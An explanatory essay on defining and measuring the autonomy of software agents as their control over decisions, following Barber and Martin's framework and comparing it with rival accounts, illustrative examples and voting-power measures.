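# Measuring an agent's autonomy by its control over its own decisions

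## Autonomy as freedom to decide how to pursue a goal

In research on artificial agents, autonomy means some kind of independence, but researchers have long disagreed about what an agent must be independent of. One view is that an agent is autonomous to the degree that it decides how to pursue a goal without any other agent, whether a person or a machine, taking part in the decision.

K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, of the University of Texas at Austin, developed this definition between about 1999 and 2002 for computer systems in which many programs work together and sometimes give one another orders. The bibliography of *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) lists an early paper by them on specifying, measuring and adjusting agent autonomy, from a May 1999 workshop in Seattle. In *Dynamic adaptive autonomy in multiagent systems* (2001), they acknowledged that no definition of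 agent autonomy was universally accepted and proposed "decision-making control" as the key dimension of autonomy.

Suppose two copies of the same program run on identical computers, each with the goal of collecting all of a certain researcher's technical reports that its computer does not already hold. Copy A works out which machine the researcher uses, looks up the reports there, compares them with the files on its own disk and downloads the missing ones. Copy B takes the same steps in the same sequence, but only because another program orders it to carry out each one. Both copies have the same code and skills and end up with the same files, so someone who inspected only the downloads could not tell them apart. But Copy A has a high degree of autonomy for this goal, while Copy B has practically none because the other program made all of Copy B's decisions.

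Copy A resembles the Internet Softbot, a software assistant at the University of Washington that handled this kind of request. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) describes how the user said what they wanted and the Softbot chose how and where to get it. The Softbot located the researcher's machine, checked which reports were available and which were already on disk, and then planned the downloads.

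### The terms of the definition

An agent is a person, software system or robot that pursues goals, so the Softbot and its user are both agents. A goal is whatever the agent is working towards, such as having all the missing reports on disk. A subgoal is a goal that serves a larger one, such as finding out where the researcher keeps the reports. Deciding how to pursue a goal mostly means choosing subgoals and who will carry them out.

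A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) imagined one in which bad weather disables a country's air-traffic control, and the computers of neighbouring countries negotiate among themselves to handle the affected flights.

An intervention is an action by one agent that changes another agent's environment, beliefs or decisions. For example, another program might delete a file that Copy A needs, tell it that a server is down, or order it to fetch a different report. Barber and Martin count only the order as reducing Copy A's autonomy. An overseer is a person or AI system entitled to approve, stop or change another agent's decisions, such as a manager who must approve each purchase a booking program proposes, or a program that screens the purchases in the manager's place.

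### One goal at a time, and by degrees

Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, built their definition in stages. They began with freedom from intervention, oversight or control by any other agent. That is too broad, because an idle program that nobody disturbs would qualify, so they added that the agent must be actively using its capabilities to pursue its goals. Next they counted only interventions in the process of deciding how to pursue a goal. They also dropped "oversight" and "control", arguing that either could have a practical effect only through such an intervention. In the final version, an agent's degree of autonomy for a goal it is actively pursuing is the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal "is free from intervention by any other agent".

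Barber and Martin define autonomy relative to a particular goal, and they use a thermostat as an example. Some people would call a thermostat autonomous and others would not. According to Barber and Martin, the two sides disagree about which goal matters. A thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range by itself, but the householder chooses the set point, the temperature it aims for. No single verdict on the thermostat can express both facts. Once each goal has its own degree of autonomy, the remaining disagreement is about how much each goal should weigh in an overall assessment. This is a judgement about importance that the definition does not supply.

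The choice of goals is harder to account for. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argue that an autonomous agent must have the right kinds of goals and be able to select among them, though it need not invent new ones. An agent with only one goal would fall short, however well it pursued that goal. Barber and Martin's scheme can cover part of this requirement, because selecting a goal is often a decision about how to serve a higher one. A householder picks a set point to be comfortable or to save money, and a more elaborate thermostat that picked it for the same reasons would have some autonomy for that goal too. But the chain of higher goals has to end somewhere. Barber and Martin speak of an agent's "higher-level goal or inherent purpose", and an agent whose designer fixed that purpose can still score at the top of the scale for pursuing it. Similarly, the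 user who gave Copy A its goal did not reduce Copy A's autonomy in pursuing it. Anyone who thinks that real autonomy includes choosing one's ultimate ends will find this too generous.

Researchers do not always separate choosing goals from choosing how to pursue them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of how people assign causal responsibility to AI, varies an AI system's self-directedness, which covers both freedom from outside control and the generation of its own goals and means. Only the freedom from control and the choice of means would matter for Barber and Martin's measure.

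Barber and Martin first defined autonomy as all or nothing, then replaced that definition with one that allows for stronger and weaker intervention. A third copy of the report-collecting program that decided every step jointly with a partner would fall between Copy A and Copy B. In the slides that accompany the text, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002, *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*) drew autonomy as a line from 0, for an agent that only obeys, to 1, for an agent that plans alone, with equally shared decisions in the middle.

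*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents that act on their own initiative, treats autonomy as all-or-nothing rather than a matter of degree. It counts an agent as autonomous only when nobody holds an operative mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization to act on someone's behalf. An agent whose owner sets its goals and can overrule it is a delegate, however rarely the owner steps in. The same agent could score close to 1 on Barber and Martin's scale for a goal that the owner leaves entirely to it. The all-or-nothing definition helps establish who answers for an agent, but it is little help in comparing a delegate that takes orders all day with one that is left alone. Barber and Martin wanted a measure for that comparison.

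### What the definition replaced

Barber and Martin reported that the more common definition of autonomy in the 1990s was freedom from *human* intervention, oversight or control. This definition suits a single program working for a single user, where there is nobody else to consider. The Softbot, for example, is less autonomous if it has to ask its user which machine to search than if it works that out alone.

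The human test fails in systems with many agents, because a person may be far removed from what any particular agent is doing. No human intervenes with Copy B after the start, so by this test it is as autonomous as Copy A, although it decides nothing. In a chain of twenty programs, each obeying the one above, all twenty would count as autonomous. If a person typed the same orders to Copy B, it would no longer count as autonomous, even though its part in the decisions had not changed. Barber and colleagues had in mind networks of people, programs that assist people, and fully automated programs. In such a network, it is arbitrary to count orders from some members and ignore the same orders from others.

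Barber and Martin were a little unfair to list Wooldridge and Jennings among those who defined autonomy as freedom from human intervention, because Wooldridge and Jennings had written that agents operate "without the direct intervention of humans or others". The wider definition was therefore already in print in 1995. Barber and Martin added a more exact account of which interventions count, the reference to a goal, and the scale of degrees.

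The human version is still in use. *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act, an explanatory passage that the European Commission publishes alongside the law, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. Lassiter and Bent's survey in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it similarly. More surprisingly, so does the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with one another across organisations. It defines a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and a less autonomous agent as one that often pauses for approval.

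The human test persists because a regulator may want to know whether a person had any chance to catch a mistake before it did harm, and an order from another program is no substitute for a human check. Copy B takes a stream of orders from machines, but it is just as unsupervised by people as Copy A. The human test is therefore a fair measure of human supervision but a poor measure of who decides, and the gap between the two grows as agents direct other agents. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies the term "agentic AI" to systems of several coordinated agents that break tasks down, delegate the parts and work with minimal human supervision. An agent in such a system can receive all its orders from other agents.

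Some recent work has moved towards the wider test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and the "user" can be a person or another AI agent. But this definition describes how developers designed the agent to work, while Barber and Martin's describes the process by which decisions are made for a given goal, and that process can change while the system is running.

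### Control, capability and task scope

People use the word "autonomy" for at least three things. Decision-making control is how much say an agent has in choosing and assigning the subgoals that serve its goal. Capability is what an agent can do when it tries, regardless of who makes the decisions. Task scope is the range, length or consequence of the tasks others give it.

Copies A and B have the same capability and task scope, and differ only in control. A less capable system can also have more control than a more capable one. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, a system with broad permissions may perform poorly on long tasks, while a highly capable one may work under close supervision.

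It is easy to confuse different meanings of autonomy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) define autonomy as completing a task without direct human intervention, but they measure the highest task complexity at which an agent still succeeds often enough, which is a capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, one of several that Lassiter and Bent collect, rises from a single automated task to all tasks without oversight, so task scope and freedom from supervision increase together.

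In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz deliberately define autonomy in terms of capability, and they also test their definition on a thermostat. They consider all the ways the room's temperature could change under the thermostat's control, and calculate what share of them reach the goal within a time limit, 20 minutes in their example. With a strong enough air conditioner, the share is 100 percent, regardless of who chose the set point. They conclude that the thermostat is autonomous in the sense of needing no human input, but not in the sense of being able to do many interesting things.

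The two approaches can even give opposite results. In Goodrich and colleagues' scheme, a robot has a higher level of autonomy if a person's help with navigation lets it reach its goal in more situations than it could alone. If that help consists of telling the robot where to go next, Barber and Martin's measure gives it a lower level. Both results are reasonable, because Goodrich and colleagues' scheme concerns what the robot can achieve with its partner, while Barber and Martin's measure concerns who decides where it goes.

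### A description, without a verdict

In Barber and Martin's sense, a high degree of autonomy is not necessarily better than a low one. They studied agents that take or give up control over decisions as circumstances change, and expected this to let agents take the initiative and seek help, among other benefits. Barber and colleagues held that the best division of control depends on the goal and the situation. They listed reasons to change it, such as an agent running short of time or resources, or its surroundings changing too fast. If Copy A doesn't know where the reports are but another program does, Copy A may do best to let that program direct it. This would reduce Copy A's autonomy but get the reports sooner.

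How dangerous an agent is depends on more than its degree of autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* ties the safety implications of autonomy to the actions available to a system, the consequences of error, the limits on the system, and the means of interrupting it. A thermostat with complete control over how it keeps a room at 20 degrees can do little harm beyond leaving someone cold, while a program with the same degree of control over how it pays a company's bills could empty the account.

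## Why only intervention in decisions is counted

Barber and Martin's definition doesn't count much of what other agents do to Copy A, even when it changes which reports Copy A ends up with. They argue for counting only intervention in decisions because changing an agent's environment or beliefs gives others much less control over what it decides.

### The argument

Giving an agent information, true or false, is belief influence. Giving it a goal or subgoal that it must carry out is task assignment. Barber and Martin classify task assignment as "goal/task determination", which covers any part other agents play in deciding what the agent will pursue.

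The argument starts from the premise that no agent can be completely free of all three types of intervention, whatever its goal. Copy A shares its network with other programs and uses what others publish to find the reports. If every such contact lowered its autonomy, the measure would mostly reflect the amount of activity around Copy A.

The other premise is that an agent with the authority to assign goals has more power than one that can only supply information. Barber and Martin observe that in an army, a firm or any coalition with a leader, the agent in charge "need not convince" a subordinate that something needs doing. It simply assigns the goal. By contrast, if Copy A receives a report that a server is down, it may doubt the report, test the server itself or wait for it to come back. The report affects the decision only indirectly, through Copy A's own interpretation. A deleted file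 has even less influence, because Copy A must notice the loss and then work out what to do about it.

Barber and Martin conclude that freedom from goal/task determination is the "primary dimension" of autonomy. Their premises support calling it primary, but not calling it the only dimension. The premises provide good reason to think that an order takes more of a decision away from an agent than a piece of news does, but they leave open whether the news takes anything away. The final definition mentions only the decision-making process, so it is stricter than their argument supports.

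Barber and Martin extended an argument from Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), which examines what features of an agent's design protect its autonomy. Castelfranchi described a "double filter" against influence. The agent believes information only if it seems relevant and credible, and it takes on other agents' goals only when this serves its own. He also held that beliefs are not negotiable, so promises and threats cannot change them. A program that offered Copy A a faster connection in return for believing that a server was down would fail, though the same offer might well persuade Copy A to stop using the server. On Barber and Martin's account, an order from an agent with authority gets past the filter on goals, unlike anything else that other agents do.

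### Sorting interventions by their main effect

A single message usually has several effects. When another program orders Copy B to fetch a report, the order slightly changes the environment by travelling over the network. Copy B also gains a belief that the other program wants the report, and a new goal of fetching it. Barber and Martin propose classifying each interaction by its primary effect. Here the new goal is the most important change, so the message is a task assignment.

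Without the rule, every order would fall into all three categories, but applying it requires someone to judge which effect is the main one. Barber and Martin admit that this can be hard. An agent's environment, beliefs and goals all affect one another, so a particular change inside the agent is difficult to trace to a particular intervention, especially if nobody outside knows how the agent works. They left classification algorithms to future work, and thought that such algorithms might ultimately depend on knowledge of the agent's internal design.

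Suppose another program reports a fault and Copy A stops using the server. The report was information if Copy A weighed it against its own tests, but it worked as an order if Copy A's code makes it drop any server that this sender complains about. An observer who saw only the message and the response could not tell which had happened. The admission is more damaging than Barber and Martin's brief treatment suggests, because most people who want to measure an agent's autonomy did not build the agent.

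### Deception, restricted options and refusable orders

Suppose a program runs a mirror site, a server with copies of files from elsewhere, and wants Copy A to download from it. The program falsely tells Copy A that the original server is down. Copy A believes this and uses the mirror. Under the definition, Copy A would have lost some autonomy if the program had ordered it to use the mirror. Because the program lied instead, Copy A keeps its full score, even though the program got the choice it wanted.

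The best reply is that the liar still depended on Copy A's judgement. Copy A might have tested the server, asked a third program or put off the job until the next day, and a commander does not run these risks. This reply is reasonable for an agent that can check what it hears but weak for one that believes everything, because a liar who knows how such an agent chooses can control it as reliably as a commander can. Barber and Martin could reclassify the lie by saying that it mainly affected the choice of server. But honest advice also aims at a particular choice, and if advice counted too, the distinction between belief influence and task assignment would disappear. The definition does not handle deception, so anyone who uses it needs a separate account of how easily the agent is fooled.

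The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes a related problem, in which a hypnotist interferes with a person's desires about which of their desires to act on. We would hesitate to call that person autonomous, even though they act on desires they endorse. Barber and Martin's definition works better for the hypnotist than for the liar, because the hypnotist mainly affects what the person pursues.

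Now suppose the mirror's program floods the other two servers with traffic until only the mirror responds, but sends no false information. Copy A has one workable option left, but it again keeps its full score because the program has changed only the environment.

One defence of this result is that a power cut could have removed the same two servers, and nobody would say that the power cut took part in Copy A's decision. Copy A also still has things to decide, such as which reports to fetch first and whether to wait for the other servers to recover. This defence is stronger than the one about lying because it separates two things that are easy to confuse, how much interference there is in a decision and how much is left to decide. But a power cut would not have favoured any server, while the program removed the alternatives in order to settle the choice. Under the definition, nobody interfered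 with Copy A's reasoning, which is correct, but the definition doesn't cover who fixed the result. An analyst could add this information by reporting how many workable options the agent had and which agents had removed the others.

In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) include such limits in their concept of autonomy. They point out that access, competition and norms can limit the outside resources available to an agent. If an agent lacks autonomy from another agent with respect to a resource it needs for a goal, it depends on that other agent. Copy A now depends on the mirror's program for its reports, so by this account it has lost autonomy from that program.

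An order that the agent may refuse causes less trouble at first. If Copy A can refuse an order because it knows a better source, the sender has to convince it, so the order works much like advice. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, similarly distinguishes goals that come from outside with no real choice for the agent from goals that the agent adopts. Orders and norms belong to the second group, because the agent can violate them and needs some motive of its own to comply.

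But one of Barber and Martin's examples of authority is an employer, and an employee can refuse an order and look for another job. If the possibility of refusal turned orders into advice, hardly any order to a human being would count as intervention. If refusal is not a real option when its consequences are bad enough, we need to specify how bad they must be. Threats raise the same problem, because they work only by convincing the target that refusal will have bad consequences. Barber and Martin's best available answer is to use their scale of degrees, so that an agent keeps more control over a decision when the consequences of refusing are milder. Their definition does not specify how to convert those consequences into a degree.

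Martin and Barber's later paper, *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* (2006), does not settle the matter either. It mentions another team's system in which an agent may reject a proposed goal if it sees no workable way to coordinate with others on it. Martin and Barber explain that in their own approach, an agent's reasons for adopting a goal may be independent of how the agents then share the decisions. Their framework therefore largely leaves out the choice to accept or refuse an order.

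### Rival definitions

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, define autonomy by where goals come from. In their framework, everything in the world is an object, some objects are agents, and some agents are autonomous. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, often someone else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with autonomous agents, which generate goals from their own motivations. A motivation such as greed may lead to a goal, such as robbing a bank, but unlike a goal it does not describe a state of affairs to bring about.

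Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may decide to recharge instead, and when it is in danger of overheating, it can decide to pause. They call this robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them. In their view, autonomy has no degrees and "either exists or it does not."

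In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe compare this view with Barber and Martin's. They accept that independence from others is a useful approximation to autonomy, with the practical advantage that it comes in degrees. But they deny that an agent loses its autonomy by depending on others. An autonomous agent may let an expert decide for it, as people often do, if this serves its own interests. Unlike a cup, which cannot refuse to hold tea, it may also refuse to help others, as Steve can when Michael asks him to help write a paper.

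This definition cannot distinguish Copy A from Copy B. Both run the same program, so either both have motivations or neither does. If both do, Copy B may have put itself under another program's orders for its own reasons, and by this definition it would still be as autonomous as Copy A. Luck and d'Inverno's test is useful for finding where a system's goals originate, but it does not show how agents divide decisions once they have a goal.

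Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* treats autonomy as a relation between two agents and a task, so an agent may be less autonomous of one agent than of another. The paper distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. The first is self-sufficiency, or not needing the other agent's resources. The second is how much the agent may decide, which has three levels. An agent with executive autonomy carries out a plan that someone else has completely specified, an agent with planning autonomy chooses its own plan for a goal it has received, and an agent with goal autonomy may have goals of its own. Barber and Martin's measure is mainly about planning autonomy.

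For some purposes, it is better to name the other agent. Copy B gets every decision from one program but may be free of its user and every other program on the network. A single score for freedom from "any other agent" hides this, and someone investigating a mistake by Copy B would want to know which agent was giving it orders.

Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that an agent becomes more autonomous as the client, their word for the agent that delegates the task, gives up checking the results, but Barber and Martin count checking only if it leads to intervention in a decision. Barber and Martin's view is more convincing when the agent does not know that anyone is checking, because the checking then cannot influence its decisions. An agent that expects to be checked may choose more cautiously, but Barber and Martin would presumably class that as belief influence.

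On both accounts, an agent can exploit another's decision without intervening in it. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. For example, a program that waits for Copy A to fetch the reports and then copies them has made Copy A part of its plan, but it has not intervened in Copy A's decisions.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's paper comes from a 1999 symposium on adjustable autonomy held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). At the same symposium, Huber argued in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* that looking only at goals is too narrow. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, its goals (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions) as separate items in its memory. Huber gave such an agent four autonomy scores, one each for its beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities (its library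 of plans).

To find each score, Huber traces every route by which an outside influence could reach that part of the agent. He counts the steps on each route at which the agent reasons about the incoming material or changes its form, and the score is the count on the shortest route. A score of zero would mean outsiders had direct and complete control. An infinite score would mean they had no influence at all, which Huber thought would probably indicate a "completely sociopathic agent".

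Huber worked out the scores for JAM, an agent program he had developed. JAM usually forms an intention in five steps. It lists suitable plans, picks one and commits to it, and Huber counts the list and the chosen plan as steps too. But two shorter routes have only three steps, so the score for intentions is 3. The scores for beliefs, goals and capabilities are all 1, because an optional procedure called the Observer can bring in outside material and change these parts almost directly. Switching off the Observer would raise these scores to at least 3.

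This approach deals with part of the problem of deception. An agent that believes whatever it hears, which Huber calls "gullible", gets a lower score for beliefs than one that checks its sources. Barber and Martin's definition would give both the same score. But Huber counts the steps without measuring how well they work. A step that lets every lie through adds as much to the score as one that catches them all, and Huber concedes that adding more steps eventually becomes "gratuitous". His scores also describe the agent's design, regardless of what anybody does to it, so Copy A and Copy B, which have identical code, would get identical scores.

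In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Eric Sanchis offers a way to compare such definitions. A definition is global if it applies to the whole agent and partial if it applies to some part or aspect of the agent, such as a single goal. It is social if it must refer to another agent, and nonsocial otherwise. It is relative if it allows several levels of autonomy, and absolute if an agent is simply autonomous or not.

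Sanchis classes Barber and Martin's definition as partial, social and relative, and Luck and d'Inverno's as global, nonsocial and absolute. The two are opposites on every criterion, so they naturally give different results for the same agent. Sanchis presents Castelfranchi and Falcone's account as a perfect example of a social definition. By the same criteria it is also partial and relative, which makes it the closest to Barber and Martin's. Huber's definition is relative, and it is partial in an unusual way because it divides the agent's memory instead of its goals. It is only partly social because the outside influences it covers include the physical environment.

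Sanchis also proposed a definition, which is partial, nonsocial and absolute, and built a program to illustrate it. The program travels from computer to computer and lists the users logged in on each. A fixed rule selects a way of travelling, and then a random draw keeps that choice, replaces it with a jump to a random computer or stops the program. Sanchis included the draw to keep the agent from being under command. The draw would make the program harder to command, but Barber and Martin would have little reason to call the program more autonomous, because ignoring orders at random gives it no more control over how it pursues its goal than always obeying them would.

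### Designers and trainers

The people who design an agent are agents too, and they shape its decisions more than anyone who deals with it later. If their work counted as intervention, every artificial agent would score close to zero, and the measure could no longer distinguish Copy A from Copy B.

Researchers on agents have mostly not counted design as intervention. Huber treats the beliefs, goals and plans that JAM reads from a file at start-up as internally generated, although a person may have written them all. Luck and colleagues hold that, by definition, nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but that designers can give it motivations that guide its behaviour through "internal imposition". Huber rejected this kind of view because, under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, an agent would count as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominated its motivations. Much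 the same objection applies to his own treatment of start-up files.

Philosophers disagree about whether the origin of a person's desires affects their autonomy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Frankfurt held that the cause of a person's desires does not matter as long as the person identifies with them. John Christman replied that their history does matter, so someone brainwashed into a desire is not autonomous with respect to it. Christman's view fits our judgement about brainwashing, but tracing autonomy back to its source raises a related difficulty. A person's standards for judging their desires may ultimately come from something they never had a chance to judge, as an artificial agent's standards obviously do. If so, the person's autonomy seems to begin with something they did not control.

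Timing alone is a poor test of what counts as intervention. Barber and Martin's definition concerns a goal that the agent is actively pursuing, which suggests that anything done before the pursuit began would not count. But suppose that the program in charge of Copy B stopped sending orders one by one and instead gave it a complete list each morning. The program would not intervene for the rest of the day, yet Copy B would decide no more than before.

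A better test is how much remained undecided when the agent began. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish closed delegation, in which the client specifies the task completely, from open delegation, in which the client leaves some or all of the plan to the agent. The same distinction can apply to design. A programmer who gives Copy A a general method for finding reports leaves it to choose the servers and the order of the downloads. A programmer who writes out every server and every download has already made those choices for it, as a commander would.

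In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about trading programs on financial exchanges. They argue that AI agents form their own society only if the agents are the "primary locus of decision-making", though a user may still give them high-level goals. Trading programs interact in large numbers under strict rules, each seeking profit for its own firm, but they rigidly carry out strategies that people have programmed. Lee and colleagues therefore regard them as a society of the firms that operate them.

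Barber and Martin's thermostat example supports the opposite conclusion. The thermostat also follows a fixed rule, and they say that it autonomously carries out the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range. By the same reasoning, a trading program could be fully autonomous in carrying out its firm's strategy. The thermostat example is the weaker of the two, because although no other agent interferes with the thermostat's decisions about how to heat the room, its rule leaves it hardly any decisions to make. If the measure is to describe an agent's say in its decisions, an agent should count as less autonomous when a rule already determines what it will do.

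Changes to a running agent are easier to classify. Luck and d'Inverno note that programmers can change a program's goals by modifying its code. A programmer who does this to Copy A halfway through its search intervenes in its decisions as directly as by sending it an order.

Training is a harder case, because a trainer rarely settles an individual choice. Suppose a retailer trains a shopping agent on thousands of examples in which the retailer's own shop is the best place to buy. The retailer never tells the agent where to buy a particular kettle, but the agent buys nearly everything from that shop. The record of each purchase would contain no instruction from the retailer, and the agent might compare several shops before each purchase. To estimate how much of the choice the retailer had made in advance, someone would have to give the same shopping list to an agent trained on different examples.

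## Calculating control from who may decide

Designers of multi-agent systems often write down in advance which agents may decide what. If the agents follow those rules, an analyst can work out how much control each one has without watching it act. For Copy B, the analyst would only need to know that another program may order every step and that Copy B must obey.

Barber and Martin needed a formal model of such rules because they wanted agents to change who decides while a system was running, and a program can change only what it can represent. In their 2006 article, they call the representation a "knob to turn".

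### Decision-makers, goals and those who must obey

Martin and Barber write a decision-making framework as a triple (D, G, C), where D is the set of agents that make the decisions, G is the set of goals they decide about, and C is the set of agents that must carry out the resulting subgoals. For Copy A, D and C both contain only Copy A, and G contains the goal of having all the missing reports. For Copy B, D contains only the program that gives the orders, and C contains only Copy B.

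Every goal in G must belong to an agent that is committed to it, but that agent need not be among the decision-makers. If G contains several goals, the decision-makers must find one plan that satisfies them all. Only one framework can apply to a goal at a time, because otherwise it would be unclear how to decide about that goal. An agent can take part in many frameworks, so Copy A might decide alone about collecting reports but obey another program about when to use the network.

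Martin and Barber separate an agent's goal from the framework that governs it. In their example, a robot has the goal of getting through a maze, and a second agent, which can alter the maze, also has the goal that the robot gets through. These count as two goals in the model, although their wording is identical. If the agents plan together, both goals go into G. If they lose contact, the shared framework ends, but each agent keeps its goal and pursues it in its own way. The robot has then gone from shared control to full control over the same goal.

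Agents enter a shared framework by binding agreement. An agent in C incurs a penalty if it turns down a task. Any agent can also end a framework by telling the others that it is leaving, which carries a penalty too. Martin and Barber rated the penalty on a scale from 0 to 4, and in their experiments it was 2 for any framework with more than one member. The agents only subtracted the penalty when working out whether a different framework would be worth having, and nothing was transferred between them.

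The model includes a penalty for refusing orders, but the definition of autonomy does not mention it, so the penalty has no effect on an agent's degree of autonomy. An agent that obeys every order gets the lowest score, whether it could leave without penalty or only with a severe one.

### Four positions and their scores

The conditions below define four positions that an agent *a* can occupy in a framework. The scores come from Barber and Martin's 2002 scale from 0 to 1.

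| Position | Who decides | Whose goals | Who must carry out the decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally autonomous | D = {*a*} | One goal, belonging to *a* | C = {*a*} | 1 |
| Master | D = {*a*} | Any | C includes at least one agent other than *a* | 1 |
| True consensus | D includes *a* and at least one other agent, all with equal say | Any | C = D | Between 0 and 1 |
| Command-driven | D does not include *a* | Any | C includes *a* | 0 |

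Some arrangements have no name in this scheme. If two managers jointly give orders to a third agent and do none of the work, neither is a master, because neither decides alone. They are not in true consensus either, because they make decisions that only the third agent must obey. The triple can still describe these arrangements.

*Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) describes how software agents in each position chose frequencies for ships' radars, which interfere with one another when they are close together and use similar frequencies. A locally autonomous agent took the other radars' frequencies as given and searched for a free one. A master chose its own frequency, then one for each follower. Followers could report that they still had interference, but under the definition of autonomy such a report only informs the master, so it does not raise the followers' score.

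In a consensus group, each agent made a plan for the whole group as if it were the master, and estimated how much interference would remain. All the members then adopted the plan with the lowest estimate, so their equal say was only an equal right to propose a plan. Each estimate depended on the proposer's beliefs about the ships' positions and frequencies. An agent that had lost track of half the ships could easily have produced the lowest estimate and so decided for everybody, even though its formal score was the same as theirs.

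### Power over others

A master with a thousand followers scores 1, and so does an agent that works alone and affects nobody. This is correct if the score measures freedom from intervention, because nobody intervenes in either agent's decisions. Power over others therefore needs a separate measure.

This number can be calculated from Martin and Barber's framework, although they do not calculate it themselves. Suppose three agents have one goal each, and the agents who decide about a goal have equal shares in the decision. Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be agent *i*'s share in deciding about agent *j*'s goal. Agent *i*'s autonomy is *s*(*i*, *i*), its share in deciding about its own goal. Its power over others is the sum of its shares in deciding about everyone else's goals. The table applies this to the five arrangements that Martin and Barber considered.

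| Arrangement | Autonomy of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Power over others |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 commands the other two | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| All three in consensus | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| Agent 1 commands agent 2, and agent 3 decides alone | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 in consensus, and agent 3 decides alone | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

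Each row adds up to 3 because there are three goals and the shares in each goal add up to 1. By this count, any autonomy one agent loses becomes another agent's power. If a designer had fixed some of the decisions in advance, the sum would be less than 3, because no agent in the system would have gained what the others lost.

The calculation also affects where consensus belongs on the scale. Barber and Martin drew it in the middle, which fits two equal partners. But in a group of ten with equal shares, each member has only a tenth of the control over its own goal, which puts it much closer to an agent that obeys orders than to one that decides alone.

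### Votes that count for more or less than their number

Barber's group started with a more elaborate description of autonomy. McKay and Barber (1998), in *Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems*, gave an agent four values for each goal: responsibility, commitment, independence and authority. Barber and Martin (2001) used much the same four values for agents in manufacturing. By 2006, Martin and Barber had reduced the description to the three sets. Equal say is the simplest case, and they note that their full model also lets decision-makers differ in strength, so that one can supervise another. However, their article gives no rule for turning unequal strength into a degree of autonomy.

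If each decision-maker has a number of votes, its degree of autonomy could be its share of the total. An agent with three votes out of four would score 0.75. This rule is an illustration and does not come from that article.

Now suppose that programs X, Y and Z share the decision about which server to use. X has 49 votes, Y has 49 and Z has 2, and a proposal needs 51. No program can pass a proposal alone, but any two can pass one together, so all three have equal control. Their proportional shares of the votes, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, understate Z's control.

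The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, corrects for this by counting how often an agent's vote is decisive. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, by Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, uses a version in which an agent's index is the number of groups that lose without it and win once it joins. Z could join nobody, X alone, Y alone, or X and Y together. It turns a losing group into a winning one when it joins X alone or Y alone, so its count is 2. X and Y also have a count of 2. Dividing each count by the total of 6 gives each program a third of the control.

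Small changes to the rules can matter more than large differences in votes. If a proposal needs 52 votes instead of 51, X and Z together fall one short. Z is then never decisive, and X and Y each have half the control. If the threshold stays at 51 but Z gives one vote to X, then X, Y and Z hold 50, 49 and 1 votes. Every winning group must now include X, whose share of control rises to three fifths. Y's share drops to a fifth, the same as Z's, although Y still has 49 votes.

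Formal weight therefore differs from control. The Banzhaf index is a better guide to control, but it assumes that every group is equally likely to form. If X and Y always agree, Z never decides anything, and if X and Z always agree, Y never does. Someone who knew only the voting rules could not tell which pair always agreed.

Dividing by the total also hides how often each program is decisive. If any two of the three programs can pass a proposal, each is decisive in two of the four possible cases. If all three must agree, each is decisive in only one, when the other two are both in favour. After dividing by the total, each program gets a third under either rule.

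For Martin and Barber, making a decision also means creating and allocating subgoals, while a vote covers only selecting them. Somebody has to create the options before anyone can select one. If only X may propose servers, Y and Z can vote down its proposals, but they can't get a server that X won't propose. Yet all three would have the same Banzhaf index as before.

### A veto that is seldom used

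A veto is a right to block a decision. Martin and Barber left veto power to future work, along with requirements for supervision and approval, although these are among the most common ways for a person to control a program.

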